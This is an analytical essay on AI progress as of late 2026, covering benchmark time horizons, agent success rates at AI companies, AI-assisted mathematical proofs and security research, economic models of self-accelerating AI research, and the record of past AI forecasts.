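The models have also improved at problems they must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because few of their tasks were still hard enough to test it. Still, the result suggests that recent gains don't come only from giving models more time to think.

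Results on open-ended work are much weaker. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

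### How agents perform inside AI companies

The most detailed evidence about real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers had used AI agents since January. OpenAI grouped their requests by how long a person would need to complete them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

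The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam read the agents' unaided success rates off OpenAI's chart. The agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam estimated that this rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times Naam's estimate. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, had forecast about 11 hours for that month, 44 times Naam's estimate.

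According to further data OpenAI published in November, unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

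By then Google had released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear requests and faulty tools. Naam calculates that predictions based on the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. Naam concludes that the famous charts are "badly misleading" about both what AI can do now and how quickly it is improving.

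### Does the comparison hold?

These ratios compare quite different things. The benchmark figures are mostly extrapolations from the ECI, since METR's suite could no longer measure the best models well. The hours also differ because METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. That is at most about two doublings, or six or seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. But ten is the top of METR's range, so the unexplained gap is probably larger.

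The definition of success also differs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher at OpenAI may make a vague request and change it halfway through. If the researcher steps in early, nobody learns whether the agent would have finished alone. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold the success rate down while ability rises.

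Benchmarks are still a poor guide to everyday work, which includes vague requests and unfamiliar code. An agent that needs a perfectly specified task is less useful than its score suggests. Naam is right that a time horizon of a working week doesn't mean an agent can replace a researcher for a week, and METR gives the same warning.

The claim about the speed of improvement is weaker, because it depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's November percentages are enough for a rough check. Suppose its two groups contain tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit METR's kind of curve to them:

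| Unaided success at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers are approximate because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures require a long extrapolation. Still, they are close to Naam's estimate of 16 minutes. They also suggest that Naam and METR could both be right about growth. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short tasks hardly changed.

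This pattern makes sense if a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in real work. Watching a training run can take hours and be easy, while a short change to unfamiliar code can be very hard. The success rate then falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in it changes the horizon a lot. On the October curve, an error of five percentage points near 80% changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.7.

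A five-month doubling in real research tasks is strong evidence that capabilities will keep rising quickly, although it covers only seven months at one company. The low reliability counts more against the claim that AI will soon match experts at research in general, because a project contains many short tasks and an unnoticed failure in one can spoil the rest.

### The six research problems by late 2026

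*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a paper by sceptics, advises people to ignore question-and-answer benchmarks and judge progress by the six basic problems it says AI must solve. By late 2026, three of the six showed measured progress.

Hierarchical planning has improved the most. Models' time horizons have grown from minutes to a working week, which would be hard to explain if models could not divide a task into smaller ones. Hindustan Times reported that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies and helpers for eight days and produced a simple operating system that starts up on a laptop. That was a single project chosen by the company that sells the model. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny part of what researchers ask agents to do.

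AI models have also become better at generalizing, though unevenly. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's skill extends to tasks it never trained on. AI solutions to open mathematical problems also suggest that generalization has improved. The failures at designing useful tests suggest that skill carries over less well to work without a clear right answer.

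Reliability has improved but remains far from the 99.999% that the sceptics ask for. An agent that fails one short task in seven, as OpenAI's did, still needs someone to check its work. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% success, because it would need many more tasks and very accurate measurements of how long people take to do them.

AI models show little sign of becoming more data-efficient. Naam notes that the best models still need far more training data than people do. Reinforcement learning arguably continues the approach of AlphaStar, which played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II after training on human games. Companies have become much better at producing practice material, which makes the problem less of an obstacle but doesn't solve it.

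Progress in learning from video is hard to judge because the main indexes don't measure it. The short horizons for operating a computer by sight show that vision lags behind text, but recognizing what is on a screen is a different skill from learning how the world works by watching it. Fable 5.2's robot control score is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model learned the skill.

Continual learning also lacks a clear measure of progress. Naam writes that models still struggle to learn reliably from experience. An agent can keep notes and reread them, which helps on a week-long project, but a person who spends a year in a job learns a great deal that never gets written down. Companies partly make up for this by releasing new models every few months, which works well for skills many customers need but much less well for the habits and history of one laboratory.

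## Has AI made scientific and mathematical discovery faster?

The low prior for rapid AI progress is based on decades when people did all the research. If AI has since made discovery easier, those decades are a worse guide to the next few years. A rise in the rate of new discoveries would be good evidence that it has, but benchmark scores can't settle the question.

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR had AI agents collect records of past discoveries, then checked whether the line on each graph became steeper around January 2026, when AI might first have had a visible effect. METR counted all discoveries, including those nobody credited to AI. This avoids arguments about how much a model contributed and includes AI help that researchers didn't mention. But the graphs leave out anything companies keep secret, and METR warns that they probably contain some mistakes.

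### Software flaws, theorems and speed records

METR found the sharpest acceleration in security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. The last column of the table extends each 2026 count to a full year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | about 11 times |
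| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | about 8 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by August 4 | nearly 3 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | about 2.5 times |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but it is credited, even in part, with only 26 of the 1,927 flaws at Microsoft. Either people are using AI without saying so, or fear of AI-assisted attacks has made people search harder.

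The rise in dangerous flaws is much smaller. In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded security flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used was 10% higher. That gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw. Discovery hasn't slowed since METR's study. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the 2026 total at more than 100,000 by mid-November.

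Mathematics was harder to judge. Combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but papers vary greatly in importance, so METR also counted solutions to problems that mathematicians had listed in advance. AI had helped to solve three of these in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another such function. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved it in July using Claude Fable 5, and independent mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. METR considered the three solutions weak evidence of faster discovery. Famous problems are solved so rarely that a few solutions in one year could be a coincidence.

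METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of optimization, which means making an algorithm better by some fixed measure. Four of them show the pattern:

- In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set level as quickly as possible. Five AI contributions account for a fairly small share of the improvement. Progress has been regular since September 2025, and unreported use of AI could explain some of it.
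- Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. The only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became between 0.6% and 13% faster with each yearly release from 2022 to 2025. Any large gain in 2026 would not have shown up yet.
- The matrix multiplication exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered it from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but by only 0.0024 since 2010, and people made every one of those improvements.

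### Why did only some fields speed up?

The ease of checking results can't be the whole explanation for AI's success in mathematics and security. A computer can also time a program in seconds, yet AI hasn't accelerated progress on speed records. METR calls this a puzzle and suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields.

People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve chess programs. Anthropic alone said it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws. AI may also be better suited to some problems than others, or companies may have trained it more heavily on some. Companies may be hiding improvements, which is especially plausible for the algorithms they use to build AI. An acceleration is also hard to see where records are poor.

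Spending probably matters, but it doesn't explain the steady trend in nanoGPT speed records. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people have used a great deal of AI on the contest with little to show for it. The way each field measures progress may explain more. Each new software flaw adds one to a count, and a large program can contain hundreds. A speed record changes only when somebody beats the best combination of ideas found so far, so the trend can stay steady even when people put in much more effort. Part of the apparent difference between fields comes from the units, as it does with transistors and crop yields.

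### Three proofs in the autumn of 2026

METR's evidence on mathematics was soon out of date. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years. Between September and November 2026, AI systems helped settle two more and half of another.

All three proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program called a kernel checks each one. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this saves mathematicians from repeatedly checking their work by hand. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they wanted proved.

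The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can grow without limit. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. This settles the prize problem in the version that allows an outside force, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can do the same without one.

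People chose the problem and organised the search. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set agents to work on all the unsolved ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

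The agents could also build on a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had worked out how to combine infinitely many smooth layers of flow into one whose speed becomes infinite. Their method needed a force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, and the missing step was to make that force smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, considers the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

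Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the nuclear forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. But nobody had shown that the quantum version makes exact mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In October, OpenAI announced a proof that it does for the "pure" theory, which describes the particles that carry a force but not the matter they act on. The proof doesn't address the other half of the prize problem, known as the mass gap, which is to show that the theory has no massless particles.

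A committee of five physicists confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matches the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Preparing a proof for a computer to check can be slow. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to September 9 and the completed Lean version to October 16.

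The main human contribution was a set of techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee complained that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit earlier work. OpenAI also exaggerated its achievement in physics by describing a related construction as a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. A critic's blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, points out that the construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass.

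The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of one half, which would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, that also covers a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

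Alpöge had prepared for this problem since student days and chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. One came from a result OpenAI had published in October. Claude then worked out much of the argument, including a crucial choice of how many times to repeat one of its main constructions. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of one of the fields involved.

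The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written kernels had accepted it. One of these kernels checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

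Explaining the proof is taking much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

### Were mathematicians short of ideas or short of labour?

OpenAI and Anthropic used general language models for these proofs, not programs built to solve one problem. This is strong evidence against the sceptic's third premise, because the same kind of model that writes software also answered questions that experts had failed to answer for generations.

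The proofs also help explain why the problems had been hard. Mathematicians may have lacked good ideas, but the shortage of talented people and the time it takes to learn what is already known seem to have mattered a lot too. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. The Riemann proof draws on so many fields that even Alpöge needed help to follow all of it.

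But the work was still expensive. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did the equivalent of about 100 years of uninterrupted work by one agent. Navier–Stokes was still a hard problem, but AI allowed a company to buy an enormous amount of skilled work and have it done in less than four days. As with chips, progress was fast despite the high price.

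Judging AI by the problems it has solved can overstate what it can do. OpenAI's staff concentrated on Navier–Stokes because it looked the most promising, so their success is weak evidence about the problems they dropped. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

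Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician to guide it. Some evidence supports this. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude failed, although Anthropic reports that it found a smaller new result. But Anthropic's models improved before November, so we can't tell how much of the later success was due to Alpöge. OpenAI's staff mostly supplied organisation and computing power, which suggests that AI doesn't always need an expert to choose the method.

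### When checking is slow

Agents using Lean can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap in it. In biology, showing that an idea is wrong can take months of laboratory work or years of trials. Some theoretical problems have no clear test. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, notes that OpenAI's model had a known theory, an existing strategy and a computer that could check every line. Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, has none of these advantages. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, adds in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that physicists haven't even agreed on what they would need to prove.

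Software has much quicker feedback than biology, but even there, faster work has led to a much smaller increase in finished products. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users for it.

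Academic papers show a similar lag. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at the records of nearly every paper posted to arXiv over about 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers about AI more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth in most other fields sped up only slightly. Established researchers put their names on more papers, mainly because teams got bigger. Papers contained no more theorems than before. Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 published proofs and found that the error rate in 2025 had either stayed the same or risen. Some of the errors were simple algebra mistakes that a language model could have caught, which suggests that many authors weren't using one to check their work.

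Most of this evidence covers the years up to 2025, before the best agents were available. The doubling of combinatorics papers came in 2026. So Brand's results are better evidence that researchers adopt new tools slowly than that the tools don't work.

### Can more research mean less progress?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that extra output can do harm. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in progress, so a shortage of papers can't be holding science back. They compare AI tools to extra lanes on a road that leads to a tollbooth, which represents the scientific community's limited ability to understand and build on new work. AI could make the queue longer by adding many minor or faulty papers. It could also help scientists make accurate predictions from a bad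 theory, which would give them less reason to look for a better one.

Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages and was unreadable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who objected that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

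But mathematicians could build on the proof before anyone had explained it properly. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and Rubinstein found that the short version passed every check. Four days later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to a wider family of functions. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger in fields where no program can reject a faulty paper. There, more papers mean more work for human reviewers, and errors they miss can mislead other scientists for years.

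### The case for a golden age

The economist Noah Smith takes the opposite view in "A golden age of science is coming", a post on the blog Noahpinion. He argues that AI removes two causes of declining research productivity, the shortage of talented people and the long training they need. In his view, companies can add chips to run more copies of a good AI researcher, and a model can absorb the literature of many fields and combine their methods.

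Smith adds that AI will shorten the wait between an experimental result and a theory that explains it. Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the light that hot objects give off, and AI might have done it much faster. People may still have to do some of the open-ended thinking, but Smith bets that they won't have to for much longer.

The results in mathematics support Smith's points about talent and breadth. They don't show that AI can overcome a shortage of good ideas, and Smith accepts that diminishing returns may eventually set in again. Faster theoretical work also doesn't shorten the experiments it depends on. Planck, for example, was explaining measurements that other physicists had already made.

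Most of the gains in laboratory science that Smith cites are in analysis. OpenAI had thousands of agents examine data on how switching off different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. Its researchers estimated that people would need between several months and a year to do the same analysis one gene at a time. The agents reproduced earlier findings, suggested new leads on brain disease, and agreed with human experts about which leads were new and valuable. Scientists still have to test the leads in further experiments. Smith calls this work, and similar work on drugs and food allergies, preliminary.

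Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of analysis. Making the analysis instantaneous would save only 10% of the time. AI could help much more by choosing better candidates to test. If better choices raised the success rate in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. We won't know whether AI has improved the success rate until the candidates it helped choose in 2026 have finished their trials.

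## Can AI speed up AI research faster than that research gets harder?

AI has sped up discovery most where computers can check results quickly, as they can in a lot of AI research. An agent can change a training program, run it on a small model and find out the same day whether the loss went down. Better models could therefore help companies build the next ones sooner. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

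Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that automating AI research would not be enough to speed it up faster than it gets harder. The number of AI researchers would also have to grow faster than the number needed.

AI companies have already automated a good deal of their research and development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

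### When does progress speed up?

Most attempts to answer the question start from a model that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology. Here it stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is how much A rises per year.
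- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β)

With λ set to 1, this is the formula Bloom and colleagues applied to chips and crops. In this formula, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

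That changes if the technology can do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats research labour as the available compute multiplied by A. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the amount of compute is fixed, L grows in proportion to A, so we can put A in its place:

growth rate ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

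Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Two examples with λ = 0.6 show how much the result depends on β.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Researchers needed to keep growth steady after A doubles | 1.8 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| Researchers that AI supplies after A doubles | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
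| Change in the growth rate | up 7% | down 19% |

When β is 0.5, each doubling supplies slightly more researchers than the next one needs. At 0.9, it supplies too few, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

An r slightly above 1 would not produce an explosion soon. If each doubling of software efficiency made progress 7% faster, progress would become ten times as fast only after 33 doublings. That would take about eight years if efficiency initially grew threefold a year, and about four if it initially grew tenfold. The software would also have to become ten billion times more efficient, and there may not be that much room for improvement.

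With larger values, such as an r of 1.9 and a λ of 1, progress speeds up tenfold in less than two years if efficiency starts out tripling each year. Efficiency has to rise only about 130-fold for this to happen. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that nothing else slows progress.

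In the model, any r above 1 makes A infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and infers that something the model leaves out must become dominant before that date. Ord also shows that A can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite, so finding that growth would accelerate isn't enough to determine how extreme the acceleration would be.

### How large is r?

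Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort double in the same time, r is 1. Tadepalli collects several estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill; Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden; and Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Technology | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
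| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. For comparison, the figures from Bloom and colleagues correspond to an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the American economy. The value for chips shows that r can be above 1 even in a technology where each step gets harder. It didn't cause an explosion because denser chips did not do the research that led to the next generation.

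The estimates of r for AI depend heavily on what counts as research effort and how fast software improves, and defensible choices give opposite answers. Tadepalli's estimate is close to 1 because efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research staff. If software has instead improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, r is 2.7. If we keep Tadepalli's efficiency figure but measure research effort by the number of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, r falls to about 0.8.

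With compute held fixed, r may also be lower than estimates from historical data, because some of the measured progress seems to have come from innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

### When AI gets better as well as cheaper

In Jones's model, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

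Cunningham and colleagues add this second effect. In their model, more efficient software raises AI's capabilities, and more capable AI increases the amount of research that gets done, which makes software more efficient again. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better software > 1

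They set r, the return to research, at 1, assuming that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and estimate that multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. For AI to speed up AI research faster than that research gets harder, each extra ECI point would therefore have to make the research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

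They estimate the actual figure from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

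Leading models have been gaining about 14 ECI points a year, so to reach the threshold, AI would have to make research about seven times more productive every year. That is a demanding condition, although the estimate behind it has several weaknesses:

- The fourfold gain is what employees said about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up every part of research. Both errors make the feedback look stronger than it is.
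- The 9% is an average over more than a year. Recent models probably helped more per point than earlier ones, since GPT-5 raised research productivity over GPT-4 far more than GPT-2 did over GPT-1.
- The threshold depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. If research inputs grow tenfold a year while software efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 32%.
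- The calculation ignores scale-dependent innovations, which add less capability when compute is fixed.

The third weakness matters most, because research inputs have been changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, describe their calibration in a METR note as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the calculation mainly shows which numbers outsiders would need from AI companies, and the companies have published few of them.

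### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects to a different part of Jones's model. The model treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

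In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can handle. With fixed compute and staff, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

If efficiency rises quickly but people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks limit the speed of the whole project. If AI instead learns to do every task but never becomes cheaper to run, the company has a fixed number of AI researchers to spread over more tasks, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

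Tadepalli measures capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then expresses each kind of improvement as a ratio to the minimum needed for acceleration, so a ratio above 1 is enough.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
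|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from the range of published estimates, many of them from the years before AI did much research. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

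On Tadepalli's figures, AI could take over research tasks quickly enough, and the main question is whether it would become cheap enough to run in growing numbers. This is surprising because sceptics usually doubt that AI can do the research at all.

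## Which forecasts did better, those from slow history or those from recent trends?

We can't yet check whether AI research will come to accelerate itself, but people have made forecasts about AI for about 70 years, and many can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Some forecasters reasoned from how slowly difficult technologies usually arrive, while others extended recent trends in AI. Their records help show how much to trust each approach.

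### Famous forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. They believed that people think in much the same way, so they expected the method to work for other kinds of thinking. By 1985 companies were selling expert systems that gave advice in narrow fields, but no program could do most jobs. In 1958 the two men had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997.

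Simon had no measured trend to extend. A few programs had solved a few puzzles, and nobody knew how much harder the remaining problems were. His failure is therefore weak evidence about forecasts that extend a long series of measurements.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. He had a recent trend to support him, as the error rate of the best programs on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from about 26% in 2011 to below 4% in 2015. Programs have since matched radiologists at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with unusual cases. American hospitals still struggle to hire enough of them, and in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places. That year Hinton said his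 forecast had been too broad and should have covered only image analysis.

Forecasts about self-driving cars missed by very different amounts. In 2012, when Google's self-driving cars had driven about 300,000 miles, its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so his forecast was about three years too early for a few people and much further off for everyone else. In April 2019 Elon Musk forecast more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, reasoning that the cars already had the hardware and needed only better software. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with a handful of cars in Austin, each with an employee on board.

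Early test drives couldn't show how close self-driving cars were to being safe. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so 300,000 miles of testing included very few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

### A tournament that expected slower progress

Failed predictions like these made later forecasters more cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated probabilities and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The tournament ended on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

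The institute published its first scores in September 2025, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes them. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
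| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

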